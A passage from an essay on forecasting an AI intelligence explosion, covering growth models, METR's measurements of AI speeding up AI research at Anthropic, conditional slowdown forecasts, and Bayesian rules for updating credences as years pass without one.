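where c is a constant and p measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If p is between 0 and 1, better AI speeds up progress, but less than proportionally, and the percentage growth rate falls over time. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the solution reaches infinity at a finite date. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give a formula for that date. If capability starts at I₀, it is I₀^(1−p) / (c(p−1)).

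Here is how capability grows if it starts at 1 and c is 0.5 a year:

| | After 1 year | After 1.5 years | After 1.9 years | After 1.99 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = ½ | 1.56 | 1.89 | 2.18 | 2.24 |
| p = 1 | 1.65 | 2.12 | 2.59 | 2.70 |
| p = 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 20 | 200 |

With p = 2, capability reaches infinity after two years. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. People in the field expect the equation to fit for a while and then break down. In the table, the AI with p = 2 is only about 20% more capable after a year than the one growing exponentially. A noisy benchmark could easily hide that difference, which makes early measurements hard to interpret.

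Jafari and colleagues suggest estimating p by checking how much faster AI improves as it becomes more capable. If capability doubles and the speed of improvement rises by half, p is about 0.58. If the speed triples, p is about 1.58. Repeated estimates below 1 would be evidence against runaway growth, as long as people could agree on how to measure capability.

### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

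Thorstad argues that AI's intelligence will not grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to far surpass people's. He considers the opposite claim extraordinary, so he wants correspondingly strong evidence for it, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it.

First, good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easiest ones early. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than 40 drugs approved by the American regulator. In the 2000s, it yielded fewer than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies kept adding people and money. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the researchers.

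He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers could make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but couldn't speed up the rest, the whole process would run only ten times faster. He expects physical limits too, such as the supply of energy. His last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields.

The case that ideas become harder to find is strong, but it doesn't settle the question. Ord sets out a standard model of research that includes the effect:

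dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If people do the research, L grows slowly and progress fades. If AI does it, L grows along with A, because more efficient AI gives a company more researchers for the same computing power. A then has an exponent of 1 + λ − β, and growth runs away if that exponent is above 1, which happens whenever λ is larger than β. Thorstad is right that β is above zero, but it must be at least as large as λ to prevent runaway growth.

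Nobody knows whether λ is greater than β. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates from a working paper that put λ at about 1.4 times β, which would be enough for runaway growth. It also quotes an estimate whose 90% interval for that ratio runs from 0.73 to 2.09. Because the interval includes values above and below 1, this evidence is compatible with both an explosion and a fizzle. A much narrower interval lying below 1 would be among the best evidence against an explosion.

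The evidence from chess depends on the choice of scale. Players are rated on the Elo system, in which every extra 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. Ord points out that a steady rise in Elo is therefore exponential growth in those odds, and neither description is obviously right. Thorstad could give a good reply, that advocates should say which scale reflects the ability to do AI research. Until they do, people on both sides can pick the scale that supports their view.

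Bottlenecks would also have to be severe to make the claim unimportant. If AI research ran ten times faster and then stayed at that pace, growth would never become infinite, but each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the old rate. Ord thinks even this could be dangerous.

Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's argument that small differences in design ability can lead to large differences in what people design. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns would remain high through many rounds of improvement. A sceptic who points to one disappointing year makes the same mistake, since one year is also too short to show the long-term trend.

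World population shows how badly such a curve can mislead. In 1960, von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbola, the curve produced when p is above 1, to two thousand years of population figures. They calculated, as Li and colleagues recall, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and Thorstad cites projections that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The curve fitted the past figures well, but then families started having fewer children.

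### Generation time

AI improves in rounds. A company trains a model, the model helps people design its successor, and the company trains that. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. He proves that capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit before then. They would fit if each round took half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 timetable, but not if the nth round took 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), because the total length would grow without limit.

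Whether AI capability becomes infinite by some date depends far more on how long each round of improvement takes than on how much it improves AI. If no round can take less than a month, capability stays finite at every date, however large the improvements are. Ord thinks rounds will probably stop getting shorter at some point, since some steps need a minimum amount of time. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over research, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off.

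A minimum delay before each improvement takes effect would rule out infinite growth, but it could still allow an explosion. Li and colleagues analysed a model in which each improvement takes a fixed time to reach the AI systems doing the research. Capability never becomes infinite in that model, but with a three-month delay, its logarithm eventually doubles about every six months. At that pace, AI 10 times as capable as today's would be about 100 times as capable as today's after six months and about 10,000 times as capable after a year.

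Observers could easily mistake very fast growth for singular growth, meaning growth that would reach infinity by a finite date. Ord shows that if AI's monthly growth rate rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and continued in that pattern, it would never reach infinity at any finite date, though many people would assume that it would. More generally, he shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because growth could later speed up or slow down. He treats estimates of p as limited evidence, and suggests also requiring AI companies to report their generation times. Those figures would help because a loop would be slowing down if its rounds stopped getting shorter while each one brought a smaller improvement.

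### How early could anyone tell?

Li and colleagues calculated how soon an ideal observer could tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. In their model, AI improves through separate ideas that arrive at random. Ideas arrive at a constant average rate under steady growth, while in an explosion each idea makes the next one arrive sooner. The observer sees every idea and knows both the original rate and exactly how much faster ideas would come in an explosion. She waits for a fixed number of ideas and then decides, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking steady growth for an explosion and at most a 5% chance of the reverse.

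The answer depends on the size of the ideas. The figures below assume that AI's capability initially doubles about every four and a half months:

| Each idea makes AI better by | Ideas she needs to see | Average wait before she decides | Average time left before the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
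| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress comes through many small ideas, an observer can recognise an explosion when AI is less than four times as capable as at the start and most of the time is still left. If each idea doubles AI's capability, AI will be 512 times as capable as at the start by the time she recognises the explosion, and she will have less than two months left. Li and colleagues offer these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

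Real observers are much worse off because they see model releases and benchmark scores, not every useful idea, and they don't know the original rate. Li and colleagues suggest, but haven't proved, that not knowing the original rate would by itself raise the number of ideas needed by about 60%. If the observer also doesn't know how strong the acceleration would be, no fixed number of ideas is always enough, because a weak enough acceleration looks the same as none.

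A year without visible acceleration is therefore only modest evidence against an explosion, and even several years might not be conclusive. In another illustration, Li and colleagues assume that AI does all the research and that the feedback is strong enough for an explosion, but that its exact strength is unknown. The median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten, because feedback just above the threshold takes very long to build up. A long delay would still be some evidence against an explosion, since most of the probability lies in the first few years after AI takes over the research.

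### METR's trials with programmers

The most direct evidence comes from measuring whether AI speeds up the people who build software. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Sceptics could reasonably take this as evidence against the idea that AI was already accelerating research.

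METR started a larger trial that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the first trial, and 4% less for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%. METR (2026) judged the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to record how long each task took.

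The people and tasks missing from METR's later trial were probably the ones AI helped most, so METR thought the true speed-up was larger than its figures suggested. This problem will get worse as AI improves, because a trial needs people who are willing to work without it. Sceptics who still cite the 19% slowdown are relying on a result about tools from early 2025, but the later trial doesn't give a precise speed-up to replace it.

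Companies' own figures are a poor substitute. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cautioned that this didn't mean they did eight times as much research. Using standard economic models, he estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. But he assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on the use of AI provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that people estimate such things badly.

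### Are AI models improving faster?

Another approach is to measure the models directly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight growth curves on four measures of capability. The research group fitted each curve to earlier results and checked how well it predicted the next six months. On three of the measures, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. On the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models have to solve in five attempts without outside tools, a single straight line fitted best.

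A pair of straight lines described the three accelerating measures better than a hyperbola or any other curve tested. The line for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was two to three times steeper than the line for older models. This looks more like a one-time increase in the rate of progress than continuing acceleration, which is mild evidence against the view that AI was already in a runaway loop by early 2026. However, several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well. The three measures also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where companies can check answers automatically and so train models more easily.

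Benchmarks can also run out of hard tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's test suite, METR could no longer tell how much better the model was than its predecessors. Understanding AI pointed out that the apparent acceleration in those months might therefore be real or a statistical artefact. A shortage of hard tasks could also hide a slowdown.

For its next study, METR examined internal Anthropic data that outsiders had never seen, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its report, published on 5 November, found that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic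 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was much less certain of that. On a simple reading, Anthropic's models would have been improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, rather than 1.9 times. People still ran the process, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

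This is the best public evidence that AI speeds up AI development, and it counts heavily against anyone who says that AI gives researchers no real help. METR's own team had not expected so much acceleration, according to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the report led many forecasters to shorten their timelines. But there are several reasons for caution:

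- The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.
- Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.
- Much of the case depends on unreleased models. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which left out the newest of them, was 1.7.
- Employees thought the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, because they answered casually and because faster individuals don't make a whole company equally faster.

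The biggest difficulty is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may well be a good reason to withhold them, but outsiders still have to rely on METR's judgement, so they should change their beliefs less than they would if they could see the data.

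METR also saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study, and it had little confidence in the conclusion. If improvements in AI really do speed up further improvements, the figure of 1.9 should keep rising as better models are used in the work. If Anthropic's models become much better by the end of 2027 but are still improving only about twice as fast as before October 2025, that would suggest the speed-up was large but had stopped growing.

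### When laboratories and the economy disagree

METR found a doubling inside one company, while the Stanford researchers found no break in the growth of output or productivity. These findings are compatible, partly because AI development is a small part of the economy. If an industry that makes up 0.5% of output grew by 40% a year instead of 20%, national growth would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. Most of the economic effect has to come from other companies using the products, and they can't use models that Anthropic hasn't released.

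The two kinds of measure also cover different work. A laboratory can gain a lot from AI that writes and tests code, because the results are quick to check. Hospitals and building firms depend on much that better code doesn't speed up, such as patients' recovery or the delivery of bricks, so Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger for them than for software.

Four of the Stanford economic indicators could also rise in an ordinary investment boom: electricity generation, energy consumption, interest rates and the share of information equipment. Companies that build data centres use more electricity and buy more information equipment, whether or not AI improves itself.

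A long divergence between AI progress and change in the wider world would be evidence against some claims but not others. If AI kept improving faster and faster for ten years while the rest of the world stayed much the same, there would have been an intelligence explosion but no Singularity. Someone who had predicted that the explosion would transform the world would have to become less confident in that part of the forecast. If economic growth rose while AI research went no faster, AI might still be transforming the economy, but not through Good's mechanism.

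### "Unless there is a deliberate slowdown"

Many forecasts of an explosion are conditional. Vinge called the Singularity the most likely outcome that wasn't a catastrophe, which leaves open how likely a catastrophe is. Others expect an explosion unless governments or companies deliberately slow AI down. Such a slowdown is no longer far-fetched, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia disagreed.

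A conditional forecast can be perfectly genuine, but it changes what a non-event proves. Rosa is 50% confident in a theory that AI will explode if left alone. If the theory is right and nobody slows AI down, she expects a 90% chance of an explosion by 2032. If it is wrong, she puts the chance at 10%. Here is how confident she should be if 2032 ends without an explosion:

| What happened before the end of 2032 | Her confidence in the theory |
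|---|---|
| Nobody slowed AI down | 10% |
| There was a slowdown, with an even chance that it was strong enough to prevent any explosion | 37% |
| There was a slowdown that would certainly have prevented any explosion | 50% |

In the last case the theory was never tested, so the quiet years aren't evidence for or against it. Rosa would be wrong to conclude that the slowdown had prevented an explosion, and a sceptic would be wrong to conclude that the theory was false.

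These figures are based on the assumption that the slowdown is not evidence for or against the theory. Rosa could become slightly more confident if companies stopped because their models had started improving alarmingly fast, but she should become less confident if the models had disappointed investors. In that case, she shouldn't let anyone call the stall a deliberate pause.

The size of the slowdown matters too. In the simplest version of the model that Li and colleagues use, runaway growth takes about 17 months. If a company permanently moves a fifth of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety, this rises to about 23 months. The explosion still happens, so a believer could not reasonably use that policy to explain ten years without one. To prevent runaway growth in this model, the company would have to move an ever-larger share of its AI workforce as capability grew, reaching about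 47% by the time AI was ten times as capable and 85% by the time it was a thousand times as capable.

Anyone who adds "unless there is a deliberate slowdown" should therefore say in advance what would count as one and how much delay it would excuse. She could require that the leading companies cut the computing power they use for AI research by at least half for a year. She should also state how likely a slowdown is. If she gives an explosion by 2032 an 80% chance without a slowdown and a 5% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 40% likely, her overall probability is 50%. A newspaper would mislead its readers by quoting only the 80%, and she would mislead the public by quoting it and mentioning the condition only after 2032.

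## How probabilities should move with evidence and with time

A believer who has listed what would count against an intelligence explosion knows which way each observation should move her credence, but not how far. Bayes' rule fills that gap. It is easiest to use with odds, which are another way of writing probabilities: 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 75% is 3 to 1, and 20% is 1 to 4. She multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false:

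new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

Suppose Nadia is 50% confident that an explosion will happen by the end of 2032. If it will, she thinks there is a 0.4 chance that nobody will measure an acceleration in AI research next year. If it won't, she puts that chance at 0.8. The year passes and nobody has measured one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = ½. Her odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2, and her credence falls to 33%. If researchers had measured an acceleration, the ratio would have been 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3, and her credence would have risen to 75%.

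An observation should lower credence in a theory if it is more likely under the alternative, even when it also fits the theory. Nadia gave a quiet year a 40% chance if her theory was right, but it was twice as likely under the alternative, so a quiet year lowers her credence.

Evidence for an explosion works the same way. Research might speed up a lot and then level off, as it would if each improvement triggered 0.9 of another. If Nadia thinks that likely, she might put the chance of observing an acceleration at 0.6 if an explosion is coming and 0.5 if it isn't. Observing one would then raise her credence in an explosion only from 50% to 55%. For the same reason, the faster progress METR found at Anthropic is only limited evidence that an explosion will follow.

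She can multiply several ratios if the observations are independent, meaning that if she already knew whether the claim was true, one observation would not help her predict the others. Three independent results with a ratio of 3 each would take her from 50% to 96%. If the three results are three articles about the same benchmark, she has one piece of evidence and should stop at 75%. People who follow AI news closely can easily count the same evidence more than once, because a single result may reach them a dozen times.

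### Conservation of expected evidence

Before the year begins, Nadia can work out that it has a 60% chance of being quiet (½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.8). So her credence has a 60% chance of falling to 33% and a 40% chance of rising to 75%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 20% + 30% = 50%, which is her current credence.

This always happens. Her credence is the chance that the explosion is coming and the year is quiet, plus the chance that it is coming and someone measures an acceleration. In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

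P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the credences Nadia might hold after looking. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a page on a forum about reasoning, gives its older names as the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. The rule implies that if an acceleration would raise Nadia's credence, the absence of one must lower it.

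The priest Friedrich Spee, who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described in 1631 what happens when people ignore this. A bad life proved an accused woman's guilt, and so did a good one, because witches supposedly tried to look virtuous. A believer in the Singularity makes the same mistake if she treats fast progress as the start of the explosion and slow progress as a sign that companies are hiding their best models. At least one of those observations has to count against her belief.

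Confidence needn't rise and fall by the same amount. Suppose a believer is 90% confident, and expects an acceleration with probability 0.95 if she is right and 0.5 if she is wrong. Her confidence should rise only to 94% if she sees the acceleration, but fall to 47% if she doesn't. The more confident she is, the less her confidence can rise, and the further she should be prepared to lower it if a result she expected does not appear.

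The rule also means that explaining away a quiet year weakens the evidence an acceleration would have provided. After her quiet year, Nadia might decide that measurements lag so far behind events that the year had a 0.76 chance of being quiet even if an explosion was coming. Her credence would then fall only to 49%. But the chance of seeing an acceleration if an explosion was coming would have been 0.24 rather than 0.6, and seeing one would have raised her credence only to 55%. She may be right about the lag, but if she is, she can't treat an acceleration the following year as strong evidence.

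### How often should a forecaster change her mind?

Outsiders rarely know what probabilities a forecaster gave to each possible observation, so they can't check each revision. But they can check whether the forecaster becomes more certain over many revisions. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows that someone who keeps changing her mind should be learning something, and so should be getting more certain on average.

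They measure movement by squaring each change in credence. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is the credence. This is 0.25 at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Here is the calculation for Nadia's first year, which she began with an uncertainty of 0.25:

| | Chance | New credence | Squared movement | Uncertainty left |
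|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 0.6 | 33.3% | 0.0278 | 0.2222 |
| Acceleration | 0.4 | 75% | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Average | | 50% | 0.0417 | 0.2083 |

Her uncertainty falls by 0.25 − 0.2083 = 0.0417 on average, the same as her expected movement.

If Nadia's credence goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). Conservation of expected evidence guarantees that q averages p, so this expression averages zero. But when p is exactly 50%, the first factor is zero whatever q is, so the test could not have caught a mistake in her first year.

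It can detect an error in the second year. She now starts at 33%, and if the same likelihoods apply, she should fall to 20% after another quiet year or rise to 60% after an acceleration. Her expected movement and expected reduction in uncertainty are both 0.0356. If she instead forgets the first quiet year and updates from 50% again, she ends up at 33% or 75%. Her expected movement is then 0.0579, five times her expected reduction in uncertainty of 0.0116. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. Augenblick and Rabin show that it tends to produce too much movement, as does overreacting to news.

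Too little movement suggests that a forecaster underreacts to evidence, or gives her existing opinion too much weight because of confirmation bias. For example, a believer at 75% might have an even chance of seeing an acceleration. If she sees one, she goes up to 90%, as she should, but if she doesn't, she stays at 75% when she should go down to 60%. Her expected movement is 0.0113, less than a quarter of her expected fall in uncertainty, because she is becoming more certain than the evidence justifies.

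The same stubbornness affects the test differently when someone starts below 50%. If a person at 33% accepts only evidence that raises her estimate, she drifts towards the middle, and the test shows too much movement rather than too little. Augenblick and Rabin accept that other tests are better at detecting drift towards one answer. For a suspected believer or denier, it makes more sense to check directly whether their revisions average zero.

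The two economists tried the test on more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their growing certainty justified, and people who revised too much on one question tended to do so on others. On the betting exchange Betfair, by contrast, price movement and the fall in uncertainty were about equal once the economists had filtered out rapid fluctuations.

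In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most AI news is a weak signal, such as another model release or a slightly better benchmark score. If this finding carries over, people who follow AI news will change their probabilities too much from week to week and still change them too little when a strong result arrives.

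A single forecaster's record proves little, though. If she starts at 50%, her squared movements should add up to 0.25 on average by the time she learns the answer, but the total can vary a lot. Augenblick and Rabin proved that a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07, the tightest limit they established. She would have to swing between 25% and 75% about nine times to exceed it. Augenblick and Rabin suspect the true limit is nearer 1.31, which would still take six swings to exceed.

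Pooling many questions helps, but they advise against relying on averages until the total movement reaches at least 3. A revision from 50% to 40% contributes 0.01, the square of the change, so reaching 3 would take 300 revisions of that size. Few people have published close to that many revisions to their forecasts about AI.

A single series of someone's probabilities can never prove that she moved them too little. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win the election unless he makes a gaffe. With three weeks left and an even chance of a gaffe each week, his chance of winning is 12.5%. Each week without a gaffe raises it, first to 25%, then to 50%, then to 100%. If the campaign were longer, the daily risk smaller, and he still made no gaffe, an observer's credence could rise in tiny steps from 50% to 100% without ever falling, and she would have made no mistake.

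### Predictable changes of mind

That example helps settle an argument about people whose views on AI keep moving in one direction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a familiar pattern in 2023. A company releases a model such as GPT-4, people find it better than the last one, and many who hadn't worried about AI become much more worried. This makes sense if the improvement surprised them. But if they could have predicted becoming more worried, they should have been more worried already.

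Some people go further and tell anyone whose credence has been rising slowly for years to "just update all the way". *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* objects that a slow drift in one direction can be consistent with conservation of expected evidence. In the politician example, the observer is nearly sure that her credence will rise slightly tomorrow, but a gaffe would send it to zero, and the small chance of that large fall exactly balances the likely small rise. If she jumped to 100% because of the trend, she would be ignoring the chance that he will still make a gaffe.

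A predictable drift in credence is a mistake only if no possible change in the other direction balances it. Someone who expects the next model to impress her should ask what result would disappoint her, how likely that result is, and how far her credence would then fall. If she can't think of a disappointing result, she should raise her credence today.

The credence that an event will happen by a given date should fall a little with each year that passes without it. That fall is likely in any given year, but the event might happen instead and raise the credence to 100%, so the expected change is zero.

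### The hope function

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied how people's hopes should change as they search for something without finding it. In their main example, an assistant puts letters in your desk 80% of the time and elsewhere 20% of the time. The desk has eight drawers, each equally likely to contain the letter you want. You open four and don't find the letter.

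A forecaster who gives an explosion an 80% chance of happening in the next eight years, and considers each year equally likely, has the same problem. These are the credences she should hold if nothing except the passing of time affects them:

| Empty years so far | Chance that it happens within the eight years | Chance that it happens next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | 75% | 12.5% |
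| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 6 | 50% | 25% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

She can get these figures by counting ten equally likely slots, eight for the years and two for "later or never". Four empty years remove four slots. Of the six that remain, four are for the remaining years, so their total probability is 4/6, or 67%, and the chance for next year is 1/6, or 17%. If she starts with a credence p spread evenly over n periods, then after i empty ones the total for the remaining periods is p(n − i)/(n − ip) and the chance for the next period is p/(n − ip).

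As years pass without an intelligence explosion, the forecaster's probability that one will happen within the whole period falls, while her probability that one will happen in the next year rises. After four years without one, she could truthfully tell a reporter that an explosion was more likely in the coming year than it had been in any earlier year. A critic could also truthfully reply, without contradicting her, that she should now be less confident that it would happen within the period.

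Most people find it hard to see how the total chance of success and the chance at the next step change as a search or wait goes on without success. Falk and colleagues asked 61 students one question about each, using either the desk or a late-night bus that might have stopped running. Thirty-five students saw that the total falls and 27 saw that the chance at the next step rises, but only 12 saw both. None of the students who were asked for numbers got all three right on either question.

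About two-thirds of the answers wrongly held something constant. Some students kept the total at its starting value. "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" one wrote. Others kept the chance for each drawer at 10%, so the total fell too fast, by ten points each time.

Drawing the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, showed people how to count the possibilities, and 18 of 54 people in one group then got the answer right. None of them could apply the method to the bus problem. In a second group, more than half of the answers about the redrawn desk were correct, but again nobody solved the bus problem that followed. Waiting for an explosion is more like waiting for a bus than searching a desk, so forecasters would benefit from working out the numbers on paper.

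A believer who makes the first mistake and keeps her total at 80% through seven empty years must give the eighth year alone an 80% chance. Only someone who began at 100% should keep the total fixed. Falk and colleagues use the example of Sherlock Holmes, who is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl and grows more hopeful with every bust he smashes. In the story he finds it in the last one. If the pearl had been somewhere else, he would have stayed certain until he had smashed all six.

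### Always twenty years away

A forecaster can say for decades that a technology is twenty years away, as the joke goes, without being irrational. Whether she is rational depends on her hazard rate, which is the chance that the technology arrives in the next period, given that it hasn't arrived yet.

Radioactive atoms have a constant hazard rate. An atom that has lasted a thousand years is no closer to decaying than a new one. Ord made the point in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), a paper about how AI agents fail at long tasks: when the hazard rate is constant, the half-life is also the median remaining lifespan, whenever you start counting. If a forecaster is sure that an event has a half-life of twenty years, which means a chance of about 3.4% each year, she should always say that her median is twenty years away. Her credence in a fixed date behaves quite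 differently:

| Empty years so far | Her median | Her credence that it happens by year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 20 | 50% |
| 5 | Year 25 | 41% |
| 10 | Year 30 | 29% |
| 15 | Year 35 | 16% |
| 19 | Year 39 | 3% |

If ten years pass without the event, the chance that it happens in the remaining ten is only 29%. If the forecaster still gives it a 50% chance of happening by year 20, without new evidence in its favour, she has made a mistake, even though she was right to keep saying "twenty years away".

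Conservation of expected evidence holds here too. If the event has a 5% chance of happening each year, the average wait is twenty years. There is a 95% chance that it won't happen in the coming year, in which case the expected date slips from year 20 to year 21. There is a 5% chance that it will happen this year, nineteen years ahead of the expected date. Weighted by these probabilities, the average date is still year 20. Because a slip is so much more likely, someone who watches this forecaster for a few years will probably see only delays.

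A constant hazard rate is a strange assumption about AI, however, since it implies that decades of research have brought the goal no closer. If a forecaster thinks that researchers are making steady progress towards an explosion, her hazard rate should rise and her median wait should shorten. In the eight-year example of the hope function, her median starts five years away and is three years away after four years without an explosion, even though the date has slipped from year 5 to year 7. A forecaster who reports steady progress and a median that is always twenty years away should explain how both can be true. She may, for example, have discovered that more work remained than she had thought.

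She also can't keep repeating the same forecast indefinitely unless she is certain of the rate. With a half-life of twenty years, there is a one in eight chance that nothing will happen for sixty years, so three failed predictions in a row would not be very surprising. The chance that nothing will happen for a hundred years is about 3%. Well before then, she should suspect the true rate is lower than she assumed.

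### Receding horizons

Nobody knows the hazard rate for an intelligence explosion, and that uncertainty can make the expected wait grow. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the chance is 20% a year, because the problem is easy, or 2% a year, because it is hard. Then ten years go by without an explosion:

| | At the start | After ten empty years |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the rate is 20% | 50% | 12% |
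| Chance that it happens next year | 11% | 4% |
| Median wait | 8 years | 28 years |
| Chance that it happens by year 20 | 66% | 27% |

Over ten years, her median date has slipped by thirty years, from year 9 to year 39, though she hasn't changed her assumptions or made excuses. Ten years without a Singularity had an 11% chance if the yearly rate was 20% and an 82% chance if it was 2%, so Bayes' rule moves her towards the lower rate.

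Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains the general principle. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time, such as a book that has stayed in print for three hundred years, to last a long time more. Ord shows that it can arise even if the thing never becomes more durable. An unknown but constant hazard rate is enough, because the thing's survival gives an observer evidence against the higher rates. The resulting timeline has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a very long wait shrinks more slowly than it would with any known constant rate.

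A simple formula describes an especially heavy tail. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, recommend it for cases where we know only that an event hasn't happened in T years of watching. The chance that it won't happen in the next t years either is

1 / (1 + t/T)

When t equals T, this is ½, so the median further wait is as long as the wait so far. After ten years without a Singularity, we should expect about ten more, and after twenty, about twenty more. Under this rule, the median date moves two years later for every year that passes.

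The formula works badly when people already have reason to expect a long wait and have watched only briefly. For example, a week after a field is founded, it would give the field an even chance of reaching its goal within another week. Sevilla and Erdil warn about such cases and prefer forecasts that use more information.

Ord shows that the horizon may keep receding even if, as a believer might argue, the hazard rate for AI rises because the technology keeps improving. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to the time elapsed, but nobody knows how steeply, and very shallow slopes are possible, the median further wait eventually settles at about 41% of the time already waited. That would be about four more years after ten years of waiting, and about eight more after twenty. The effect disappears if the hazard rate grows exponentially. It also fades if the forecaster is sure of some minimum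 rate. In the example with two rates, the minimum is 2% a year, so the forecaster's median wait can never exceed about 34 years.

A wide spread of possible dates is reasonable for AI. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that most of us should spread our credence over a broad range of years rather than pick a side, because well-informed experts have disagreed for so long. Anyone who does this and gives substantial weight to late dates should expect her median to move later whenever a few years pass without the event.

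### Years, researchers or computing power

So far, every year without a Singularity has counted equally as evidence. But a year in which companies train much larger models is a better test of whether scaling works than a year in which they don't, so a forecaster has to decide whether to count years or something else.

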